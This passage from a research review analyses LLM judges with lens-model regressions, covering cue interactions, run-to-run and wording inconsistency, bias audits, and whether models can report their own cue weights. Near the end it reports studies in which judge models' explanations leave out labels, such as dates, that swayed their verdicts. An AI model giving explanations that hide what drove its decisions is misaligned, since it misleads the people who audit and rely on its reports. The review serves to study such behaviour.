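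A high AUC can also occur with strong interactions. Suppose a model approves only applicants with both a high income and a good history. The weighted sum ranks all of these applicants above everyone else, so the AUC is 1. An additive score with a threshold would make the same decisions, so this interaction may not matter to the lender.

A second, more harmful invented model approves applicants with good histories and rejects those with bad ones, but does the opposite for foreign workers, who make up 5 percent of applicants. Half of the foreign workers and half of the other applicants have good histories. A regression without interactions gives history a large weight and foreign-worker status none, because the model approves half of each group. The regression's AUC is 0.95, slightly higher than for any of the five real models. An auditor relying on it would see an excellent fit and no sign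 of discrimination.

To detect this, the auditor would have to add the product of history and foreign-worker status to the regression, or fit the two groups separately. Weller and Barkett did neither, and they acknowledge that their weights can't represent interactions. Searching all 190 pairs of the 20 cues would have had little power anyway with only 600 cases. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved just 33 of those applicants, so even its weights for individual cues are based on little evidence.

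### Judges that supply their own cues

When a language model compares two chatbot answers, the cues are qualities such as clarity, which also have to be judged. The same model can do this. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure from Feuer and colleagues that uses two regressions of a judge's overall verdicts on its own scores for each criterion. One is linear, and the other adds squares and products of the scores. The higher of the two R² values ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini.

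The difference in fit between the two regressions would have helped measure configural cue use, but the published measure keeps only the better fit. On the data used for fitting, the regression with more terms always fits better. An R² of 0.10 still shows that pairwise interactions among the scores can't account for most of the variation in DeepSeek's verdicts. Noise or qualities outside the criteria must explain much of the rest, unless DeepSeek's rule is more complicated than pairwise interactions can capture.

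In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used many more cues. They had 21 language models choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs, and separately asked each model which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including correctness, warmth and verbosity. They asked about each attribute twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted only the judgments that stayed the same. Their main analysis of weights leaves out the two smallest models, which picked the second answer about 80 percent of the time when judging attributes.

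For each of the 19 remaining judges, Cao and colleagues fitted an additive logistic regression to its overall choices, first with the judge's own readings of the answers and then with shared readings based on the majority of judges. This design separates how a judge reads the answers from how much weight it gives each attribute. Laubrock also draws this distinction inside the model.

| | Judge's own readings | Shared readings |
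|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the judge's choices | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Average correlation between two judges' weights | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The averages barely changed, so the differences in weights don't arise merely because judges read the answers differently. They also aren't mainly estimation noise, because the estimated weights still correlated at 0.94 in simulations where all 19 judges had the same true weights.

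The choice of readings mattered more for individual judges. Using shared readings instead of a judge's own lowered prediction accuracy from 87.0 to 83.5 percent for Gemma-4-31B, but raised it from 77.5 to 80.0 percent for Qwen3.5-4B. A judge's own readings include both its particular interpretation of the answers and its mistakes, and the majority vote that produces the shared readings removes both. Whether a judge's own readings or the shared ones predict better presumably depends on how noisy its own readings are.

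Some weights also changed considerably. On a scale where a judge's average weight has a size of 1, harmfulness had a mean weight of −5.7 when judges' own readings were used and −2.5 when shared readings were used. This may be because a judge that dislikes an answer is more likely to call it harmful, much as a history of illness led radiologists to report more features on an ambiguous film. If so, the judge's own readings would make harmfulness look more influential than it was.

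Different weights sometimes led to the same choices. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B but kept its readings, accuracy fell only from 82.2 to 79.9 percent. Such substitutions do little harm because the attributes overlap, as Dawes's work on linear models would suggest.

An additive model predicted about four in five choices, but Cao and colleagues didn't test whether adding interactions would improve it. They also asked for each overall choice only once, so the remaining errors could come from noise, interactions or unrecorded qualities. They caution that a linear fit does not imply that a judge combines attributes linearly, since the judge may weigh an attribute differently depending on the question.

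One of their results may reflect something the fixed weights miss. When they gave four judges a rubric with six criteria, the original attribute readings predicted all four judges' choices less well, by about three percentage points. The rubric may have made the judges combine attributes configurally, but it may equally have changed how they read the answers or made their choices noisier.

### Generic sentences and noisy cue ratings

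A study of generics did test for an interaction. Generics are sentences, such as "Ducks lay eggs", that describe a kind without stating how many of its members have the property. People accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes.

Two cues help to explain this. Prevalence is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property. Cue validity is how strongly the property points to the kind, such as how likely an egg-laying bird is to be a duck. In an earlier study of people, Ryu and colleagues found this rule for sentences that attribute a property to a kind:

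acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

P is prevalence (0 to 100), C is cue validity (−3 to 3), and acceptability also runs from −3 to 3. An extra point of cue validity adds about 1.2 points to acceptability when prevalence is near zero, but only about 0.2 when every member of the kind has the property. This is why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do.

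In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to rate acceptability, prevalence and cue validity in separate prompts. They used 64 property sentences from the human study and 582 naturally occurring ones, and tested the interaction between prevalence and cue validity with different ratings of the two cues.

| Sentences | Who rated the two cues | Models with an interaction in the human direction | Statistically significant |
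|---|---|---|---|
| 64 from the human study | The model itself | 8 of 12 | 1 |
| 64 from the human study | People | 12 of 12 | 2 |
| 582 natural sentences | The model itself | 11 of 12 | 4 |
| 582 natural sentences | Average of a group of similar models | 12 of 12 | 7 |

No model had a significant interaction in the opposite direction. The pattern was clearer with averaged ratings, as expected if noise in the cue ratings had been hiding it.

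In the loan judge example, suppose a coder records income and history each correctly for 90 percent of applicants in a balanced experiment, with random errors. The estimated coefficients for the separate cues shrink to 80 percent of their true values. The interaction shrinks to 64 percent, because an error in either cue corrupts the product. Its true coefficient of 5 becomes 3.2, and the variance it explains falls to 41 percent of the true amount. More applicants would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the shrinkage.

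A model's single whole-number rating is a noisy cue of this kind. Ratings from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were the least reliable, and averaging across these models strengthened the interaction in five of the six. Averaging made little difference for the larger models. Besides removing noise, averaging replaces a model's own assessment of ducks with that of similar models, as the shared readings in *JudgeProfile* replaced each judge's own view.

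The rating scale could also cause part of the interaction. Once prevalence has brought a sentence's rating close to the maximum of +3, high cue validity can't raise it much further. When Abassy and colleagues reanalysed the natural sentences with a regression that allows for this ceiling, using each model's own cue ratings, the number of significant interactions fell from four to one. They don't report the same check for the averaged ratings, where the evidence for an interaction was strongest.

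Adding the interaction barely improved prediction. It improved the fit on held-out sentences for one model in the smaller set and three in the larger, and never raised R² by more than 0.02. For people the gain was 0.03, so a humanlike interaction would also produce a small gain.

Prevalence and cue validity explained between 3 and 42 percent of the variance in the models' ratings of the 64 sentences when the models rated the cues themselves, compared with 55 percent for people. The strongest additional predictor was the model's own rating of whether the sentence was factually accurate, which often doubled the variance explained on the natural sentences. Once the regression included that rating and another of whether the sentence claimed too much, prevalence and cue validity added almost nothing.

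The models do use prevalence. A model's accuracy rating for "Ducks lay eggs" depends partly on how many ducks lay eggs, so the rating is itself a judgment based on the cues. A regression without the rating estimates the whole effect of prevalence, and adding the rating limits the estimate to the part that does not pass through the model's judgment of truth.

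## Consistency across runs, wordings and response formats

Additive regressions predicted about four in five of the choices that language models made between chatbot answers. Some of the choices they missed may reflect inconsistency in the models' judgments. Researchers use "inconsistency" in several senses, and a judge can be consistent in one sense but not in another.

| What stays the same | How to test it | Component of variance that reveals a failure |
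|---|---|---|
| The answer to the same prompt | Send the identical text again | Run-to-run noise |
| The answer after rewording or reordering | Change the instructions or the order but not the case | An effect of wording or order, on all cases alike or on some more than others |
| The cue weights in another response format | Ask for ratings, then for rankings or decisions | An interaction between the format and the cues |
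| One weighted sum behind all the answers (a high R_s) | Regress the judgments on the cues | Everything the sum misses, including curves, interactions, unrecorded cues and noise |

The invented judge who gives points only for having both a high income and a clean record could pass every test except the last.

### Repeating the same prompt

In the hiring experiment, 2.48 percent of freelancer-project pairs received different scores across three runs, and no score changed by more than one point. Three scores that span one point have a variance of at most a third, so run-to-run noise made up at most about 0.5 percent of the variance in Gemini's scores. The weighted sum left 10 percent of the variance unexplained. Nearly all of that 10 percent was therefore a repeatable response to the text, such as an interaction or an attribute that the regression left out.

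The 2.48 percent figure doesn't show how large other kinds of inconsistency could be, because Hoffmann and colleagues used the same wording in every run, at temperature zero. If a phrase in the instructions had raised the weight on experience, it would have done so in all three runs. The weights did shift when Gemini ranked freelancers instead of rating them. The cause is hard to determine because the appendix has the scoring instructions where the ranking instructions should be.

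*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) shows that repeating a prompt can reveal little about a model's consistency. Four small open models each chose the better of two answers for 100 pairs. None changed a verdict when given the same prompts again, but the models changed between 19 and 47 verdicts when the two answers swapped places. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar result in a task where models picked 20 genes from a list. Each prompt gave highly stable picks from run to run, but for some models two similar wordings produced lists with very little overlap.

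Run-to-run noise is larger when the temperature is above zero. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Differences between runs made up 7.8 percent of the score variance, compared with 16.7 percent for differences in the models' overall severity and 14.3 percent for disagreements between models about particular essays. The temperature setting caused between 38 and 100 percent of the run-to-run variance, depending on the model.

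Rewording the scoring guide changed the models' severity ranking more in one case than in the other. After a paraphrase in Portuguese, the order from most to least severe stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.89). After a paraphrase of the English guide for a second set of essays, the correlation was only 0.56, which means that about one in five pairs of models switched order.

### Counting changes beyond chance

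Suppose a model changes its verdict in 26 of 100 cases after someone adds a fake citation to one of the answers. If it also changes 10 of 100 verdicts when it receives the same prompt a second time, the citation can't be responsible for all 26 changes.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) corrected for this variation between identical runs. They studied seven language models and eight typed decision models, which, like Jev, return probabilities instead of text. They sent each of 972 original prompts twice and each of 13,251 altered prompts once. The alterations included swapping the answers and adding a claim that most people prefer one of them. The researchers calculated the excess, which is the share of verdicts that change after an alteration minus the share that change when the original prompt is repeated.

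The excess of 16 points in the citation example slightly understates the true effect. If the citation alone would change 20 of 100 verdicts and chance changes one verdict in ten, chance reverses about 2 of those 20 changes and changes about 8 of the other 80 verdicts. That leaves 18 + 8 = 26 changed verdicts. In general, if an alteration changes a share q of verdicts and chance independently changes a share r, the excess is q(1 − 2r).

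The correction matters because repeatability differs between models. On 439 pairs of answers to user questions, the language models repeated between 90.7 percent (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 98.2 percent (GPT-6.1 Sol) of their verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B repeated only 91.1 percent, even at temperature zero. It wrote an explanation before each verdict, so a small numerical difference early in the text may have changed the conclusion. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7 percent. The median typed decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests when measured by the raw share of changed verdicts, but in only three when measured by the excess.

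Swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the five language models from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for an early GPT-4o. For the typed decision models, the figure was as high as 24. Clef Flash, a typed decision model, repeated nearly every verdict when rerun, but changed 9.4 percent of them when the same text was split into separate labelled fields instead of sent as one block.

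The alterations mostly flipped verdicts in close cases. In all but two of the tests, 30 percent of the typed decision models' verdicts flipped when the original probability was below 0.6, compared with 3 percent when it was above 0.9. An analyst who looks only at verdicts may therefore find that an irrelevant cue seems to interact with every cue that makes a case close, even if the irrelevant cue's effect on the log-odds is constant.

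### Position, wording and format in one audit

Discrimination audits depend on the weight of one particular cue, so they are useful for studying the effects of response format. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Names signalled the applicants' race and gender, and the models gave ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no decisions, or rankings of four applicants.

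| Effect | Estimate in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First place in the list, in rankings | 0.094 | 0.03 to 0.18 rank positions (estimate 0.11) |
| Largest demographic effect in rankings | 0.049 | not given here |
| Difference between those two effects | 0.045 | −0.167 to 0.057 |
| Black rather than white name, in hiring ratings | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Change in that effect between rating and ranking | 0.01 | −0.15 to 0.17 |
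| Change in that effect under two rewordings of the rating instructions | −0.01 and −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.06 and −0.08 to 0.04 |

None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. The estimated effect of being listed first was about twice the largest demographic difference, but the interval for the gap between them includes zero, so the audit doesn't establish which is larger. The interval for the change between rating and ranking also includes a reversal as large as the one in the aid benchmark. A later extension with 600 more sets of four applicants ruled out a ranking penalty of the published size for Black applicants in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

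When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the effect of a Black name under one paraphrase of the instructions was −0.01 standard deviations. Rewording had at first seemed to have a large effect, with applicants with Black names appearing to lose 0.32 standard deviations, but the schedule for the reworded prompts had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names.

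This is good evidence that two paraphrases barely changed the weight of race in hiring ratings. But the test covered only race, which had little weight to begin with, so the weights of other cues may still depend on wording.

### How wording can imitate configural judgment

Other studies have found that wording changes cue weights. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for hotel features, such as a view or club lounge access. Paraphrasing the scenarios hardly changed the estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro but made them vary more for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.3 70B, they varied so much that some features had negative values under some wordings. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared 50 prompts and concluded that the choice of prompt could activate or suppress each preference it measured.

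A new wording can also raise or lower every answer without changing any weight. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of an instruction shifted a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while substituting synonyms shifted them by about 3. Such a shift is easier to handle because it cancels out when every case appears under every wording.

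To see what a change in weights does, take an additive version of the invented loan judge and let the weight on repayment history depend on the prompt:

score = 50 + 10 × income + (15 + 5w) × history + 5 × employment + noise

Here w is +1 under wording A and −1 under wording B, and the noise still has a variance of 25. No cue changes the effect of another on the model's judgments.

A researcher who uses only wording A will estimate the history coefficient at 20. More runs will make that estimate more precise, but they can't show that the coefficient is 10 under wording B. A researcher who mixes the wordings evenly without recording them will get 15, the correct average. But the 5w × history term will add 25 to the variance of each applicant's scores, so the judge will look twice as noisy as it is.

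Wording is most misleading when it varies with a cue. Suppose the lender has separate forms for high-income and low-income customers, one with wording A and the other with wording B. Then w equals the income code, and the extra term becomes 5 × income × history. This is the same interaction as in the configural loan judge, so no analysis of these scores could tell the two judges apart. The false race effect in the audit arose in a similar way, from a schedule that tied names to applications. Presenting every case under every wording avoids the problem.

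### Treating wording as a random factor

Psychologists had already faced this problem with words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts Clark's 1973 description of the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test particular words and draw conclusions about language in general. The usual remedy is to treat the words, or here the wordings, as a random sample from a larger population.

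For the loan judge, the regression would give each wording its own deviation from the average score and from each average cue weight:

score = (b₀ + u₀) + (b₁ + u₁) × income + (b₂ + u₂) × history + (b₃ + u₃) × employment + noise

The b's are averages over all wordings, and each wording has its own u's. u₀ is called a random intercept, and the other u's are called random slopes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) presents a basic model with only random intercepts and advises adding slopes where an effect may vary. Studies of cue use need the slopes, because an intercept can only account for a shift in all the scores. A researcher testing for an interaction should also add the product of the cues and give it a random slope.

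The result is an average weight and a measure of how much that weight varies with wording. As with the backgrounds in the loan files, extra runs can't make up for too few wordings, but each wording still needs several runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with one sample per prompt, the effect of the prompt can't be separated from sampling noise.

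Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt but shifts its scores with the phrasing. This judge would appear perfectly reliable across repeated runs of the same prompt. With three phrasings, the estimates of the variance due to phrasing were correct on average, at 0.177, but had a standard deviation of 0.183 across simulated studies. When there are many cases, the relative error of the estimate is roughly √(2/(W − 1)) for W phrasings, so it falls from 100 percent with three phrasings to about 32 percent with twenty.

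The sample of wordings should resemble the prompts people will use. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that paraphrasing changed Llama 3.3 70B's preferences between countries far less than changing the setting did, for example from a news article to a Reddit post. Paraphrases alone may therefore understate how much a policy varies in practice. Standardising on the best wording is also difficult. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features, including formality, and found that none of the features consistently raised agreement between models.

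A lender that uses only one prompt can take the simpler option of auditing that prompt, treating the result as a local policy, and repeating the audit whenever the prompt changes.

### Would a linear copy be more accurate?

Linear models of human judges often predict outcomes better than the judges do. No published study seems to have tested whether this also holds when the judge is a language model.

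The lens model equation gives the condition. With a positive G, the linear copy is more accurate if C is below this value:

G × R_e / √(1 − R_e²) × √((1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s))

With G at 0.70 and R_e at 0.80, as before, the threshold is 0.31 for a judge with an R_s of 0.80, the average for people. It is only 0.15 for a judge with an R_s of 0.95, about the value for Gemini in the hiring experiment, because a linear copy that fits the judge more closely has less to correct.

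Much of what a linear model misses in a person's judgments is random error, which is unrelated to the outcome and so keeps C low. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, cite research in which people became less consistent as the number of cues grew, whereas language models were often more consistent annotators. If a language model's residual is mostly a repeatable response to the text, C depends on whether that response is valid. Replacing the model's judgments with those of a linear copy would improve accuracy if the model reacts to irrelevant phrases, but reduce it if the model uses important information outside the recorded cues.

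The essay scores suggest that there is little noise to remove. For a typical model in Sunkavalli's study, run-to-run noise was about 9 percent of the variance in its scores. Removing all of it would raise a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores to only about 0.55. Averaging three runs would achieve about two thirds of that gain and keep any valid interactions that a linear copy would discard. Sunkavalli also found that repetition made scores stable but not as accurate as human scores. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best model's three-run average differed more from the human scores than two trained raters differed from each other.

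A linear copy is therefore most likely to help when the model's weights are roughly right, its answers vary a lot between runs or wordings, and its interactions are mostly mistaken. It can't correct wrong weights, such as those that barely matched the repayment labels in the German credit data. A fair test would use new cases with known outcomes and compare the linear copy with both a single call and the average of the same calls. Averaging alone may be enough, as it was for Goldberg's 29 psychologists.

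## What models say about their own cue weights

Capturing a judge's policy takes many judgments and a regression, so a lender may prefer to ask the model which facts it relies on. Judgment researchers have long asked people the same question and compared the weights they state with the weights a regression recovers from their decisions. Researchers call the match self-insight, and it is usually partial, as it was for the models in the credit study.

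### Stated and captured weights in people

In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to make 14 choices among three invented high schools, each described by seven attributes such as graduation rate. Participants then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four experiments, the average correlation between stated and captured weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Earlier studies had typically found 0.40 to 0.70.

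Fourteen choices are too few to estimate seven weights precisely, so even perfect self-knowledge would produce a correlation below 1 between stated and captured weights. In their first experiment, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated respondents who applied the participants' stated weights exactly. Their captured weights correlated with their true weights at 0.79 on average, compared with 0.52 for the real participants. Measurement error therefore explains a little under half of the shortfall from 1. It may explain more, because the simulation left out the inconsistency in real people's choices.

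Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes. The weights participants stated correlated with those captured from their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in one with films. After reading a description of the homes task, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

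Morris and colleagues argue that earlier researchers misjudged self-knowledge by assuming that everyone used a weighted sum. Only 40 percent of their participants did. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute, and the researchers fitted those rules too. Some of the high correlations were easy to achieve because about half of the people choosing homes used one attribute and only had to name it. Excluding those people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Describing the rule was harder than stating the weights. Between 35 and 47 percent of participants identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17 percent expected from guessing.

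The two studies' results aren't directly comparable. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated weights across people, which shows whether people who say they care more than others about graduation rates actually do. Morris and colleagues correlated them across attributes, which shows whether a person knows which attributes mattered most to them.

People may also work out their weights by observing their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants seem to have known something their choices alone didn't reveal.

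Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that the regression can be wrong as well as the judge. In one example, the judge was a formula with seven cues, and the regression researchers normally apply to people detected only five of them. A person who followed that formula and truthfully listed seven cues would have seemed to lack self-insight.

How the researcher codes the cues also matters. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much attributes such as factuality mattered to them and then rated AI responses. People who prioritised an attribute favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a text measure of it. Likewise, a lender who codes "stability" as years in the same job might wrongly conclude that a model misreports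 how much weight it gives stability.

### Naming the attribute that decided a choice

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two software products. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high (for drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability). Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model picked an option and named the most important attribute for that choice. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" setting.

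Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to fit each model's policy in each theme and another 100 to test it. Every problem appeared in four versions that varied the order of the attributes and swapped the labels A and B, and the model answered each version three times. The policy was an additive logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

For each attribute, d is A's level minus B's, from −2 to 2, and the attribute's contribution is b × d, where b is its regression weight. The driver of a choice is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 towards A and safety contributes 2 towards B. The regression predicts B, and safety is the driver even though efficacy has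 the larger weight.

The regression matched 80.4 percent of the test choices. A rule with equal weights matched 69.2 percent, and a count of the attributes favoring each option matched 63.4 percent. The models named the driver in 61.0 percent of responses. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the drug's packaging or the thickness of its label's border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3 percent of responses, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

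The 61.0 percent agreement rate understates how well the models identified the attribute that drove their choices. In 19.6 percent of responses, the regression predicted the option the model didn't choose. A model that named an attribute favouring its choice couldn't match the driver in these responses, so they would account for half of the disagreements, and agreement in the rest would be about 76 percent. Near-ties between the top two contributions explain many of the other disagreements. When the driver was redefined to favour the option the model chose, the named attribute differed from it in 42.0 percent of responses in the quarter with the smallest gap between the top two contributions, and in 11.0 percent in the quarter with the largest gap. However, an option was usually better on only one or two attributes, so a model could often name the driver by chance.

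Freedman and Toni also tested which attribute mattered when the regression and the model identified different ones. In 314 such cases, deleting the attribute the regression identified from both descriptions changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, and deleting the one the model named changed it 36.0 percent of the time. When the attribute was instead set to medium for both options, the choice changed 59.6 and 30.6 percent of the time, respectively. Some of these changes must be noise, because in the main experiment two answers to the same problem, across versions and runs, differed 26.7 percent of the time. But noise should affect both figures, so the gap between them is good evidence that the regression identified the influential attribute more often than the model did.

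Asking about all four attributes didn't help. In a new conversation, each model scored how decisive each attribute difference was, from 0 to 1, and the highest-scoring attribute was the driver in 61.3 percent of cases. Some models' scores seem to partly reflect how important an attribute is in general. In three of the eight model settings, attributes on which the options were tied still received a positive score 87 to 89 percent of the time, although a tie can't favour either option.

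### An additive model against a lookup table

If the models had combined attributes configurally, the additive regression might have misidentified which attributes drove their judgments. Freedman and Toni therefore fitted two alternatives. One was additive but curved, with separate coefficients for attribute differences of one level and two levels. The other was a lookup table with a separate probability for each combination of the four attribute differences, so it could represent any interaction among them. Where data were sparse, the table relied more on the curved model's prediction.

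| | Linear additive | Curved additive | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test choices matched | 80.39% | 80.45% | 80.56% |
| Named attribute was the driver | 61.00% | 60.94% | 60.49% |
| Prediction error (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | 1.2068 | 1.1951 | 1.2035 |

The lookup table matched only about 50 more of the 28,800 test responses than the linear model did, and its prediction error was higher than the curved model's. Allowing interactions also did not bring the drivers closer to the models' own answers. Missing interactions therefore probably do not explain most of the disagreement in this experiment.

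The comparison could still have missed moderate interactions. Problems with a trade-off have 464 possible combinations of differences, and each table was fitted to 4,800 responses, or about ten per combination. On average, those ten came from fewer than two distinct problems. The table also used only differences, so it treated low against medium safety the same as medium against high. If a model gave weight to safety only when both drugs were highly effective, all three fits would miss it.

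### Reporting weights learned in training

A model may state sensible weights simply because it knows what people usually care about. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by inventing 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and giving each one random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each chooser, without showing the models the weights.

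The weights captured from the models' new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute, and these reports correlated with the captured weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Before fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guesses about the weights explain little of the result.

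Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the choosers. Accuracy for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new choosers, where the models had learned no weights and had to rely on their own assumptions, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Both final values are within the range Morris and colleagues found in people. The policies that the models learned were weighted sums by design, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could report an interaction.

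A model may report its cue weights accurately without inspecting how it chooses, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeat this objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, noting that the models may be retrieving stored knowledge about themselves. Training on Macbeth's choices might teach a model that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and the model could then recall this like any other fact. Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent something about those states instead of merely using them. Accurate reports can't show that a model meets the second condition.

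A stored fact is useful to an auditor as long as it is true, but a model's choices can change without a matching change in its reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) observed this gap in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, where they trained Qwen3-32B on choices of this kind but never on reports. At an early checkpoint, the captured weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but the model's reports correlated with the captured weights at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

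Atkinson and colleagues then looked for internal differences between accurate and inaccurate reporters. They built 32 pairs of models from the two checkpoints and taught both members of each pair the same new chooser's preferences. Both chose accurately, but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

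This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same learned material as the choices, which is evidence against the models having memorised a separate description. But it doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' second condition, because one stored preference could produce both the choice and the report without any monitoring. The two groups' similarity scores also overlapped, so a low score is weak evidence about whether a particular model's report is accurate.

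### Influences that explanations leave out

Models that judge other models' answers often give a short reason with each verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false labels to pairs of factual answers and pairs of stories, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which item in each pair was better. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72 percent of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, but 42 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. Labels naming a human, an expert or a language model as the source also shifted verdicts. Neither model mentioned a label in any explanation.

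*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a larger study of six models, found exceptions. In these examples from its results, the shift is how much the judge's rate of picking the first text changed after the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human or AI source | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
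| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Whether a label appears in a model's explanation is a poor guide to how much it influenced the verdict. Claude's verdicts depended heavily on the date, which never appeared in its explanations. Qwen's explanations often included ethnicity, though it hardly affected the verdicts.

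Leaving out an influence is different from denying it. After giving its verdict, the model had to explain briefly why the chosen text was better. It could reasonably treat this as a request to defend the verdict rather than list everything that affected it. Asking directly whether the date mattered would be a fairer test of self-knowledge, although the question itself might increase the model's attention to the date.

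### What a list of weights can't express

A judge with perfect self-knowledge can still fail these tests if its policy is configural. If asked for the weight of income, the invented loan judge could truthfully answer 30 points (the effect of income with a good history), 10 (with a bad one) or the average, 20. If most applicants have good histories, the captured weight may be 28, and an auditor who compared it with an answer of 20 would wrongly conclude that the judge had made an error. The problem is worse for a judge like Claude Opus 4.7, because the effect of a source's history fell almost to zero in one condition.

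Asking for the most important attribute has a similar flaw. When the judge gives 4 points only to applicants with both a high income and a clean record, an applicant with both would lose all 4 points by losing either one, so the two attributes are equally decisive. If the judge names income but noise in the regression makes the clean record look slightly more important, the comparison counts this answer as a failure of self-insight.

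Letting the judge describe its rule freely avoids this restriction, but the researcher has to turn the description into an equation. Hoffman tried this with psychologist D's account of two scores that mattered only in combination. The resulting equation predicted D's judgments less well than a weighted sum did. Either D's account was wrong or Hoffman's equation didn't capture what D meant.

Predictions are easier to score. A researcher could describe an applicant to the model and ask how its score would change if one cue changed, if another changed, and if both changed together. Each question would go in a separate conversation, and the researcher would then collect the actual scores. For an applicant with a low income, a bad history and long employment, whom the loan judge gives 35 points, the correct answers are:

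| Change to the applicant | Actual change in score | Change expected from adding the separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| High income | +10 | +10 |
| Good history | +20 | +20 |
| Both | +50 | +30 |

The predicted interaction is the predicted change for both cues together minus the sum of the predicted changes for each cue alone. The correct value here is 20 points, and for an additive judge it would be zero. None of the studies above ran this test.

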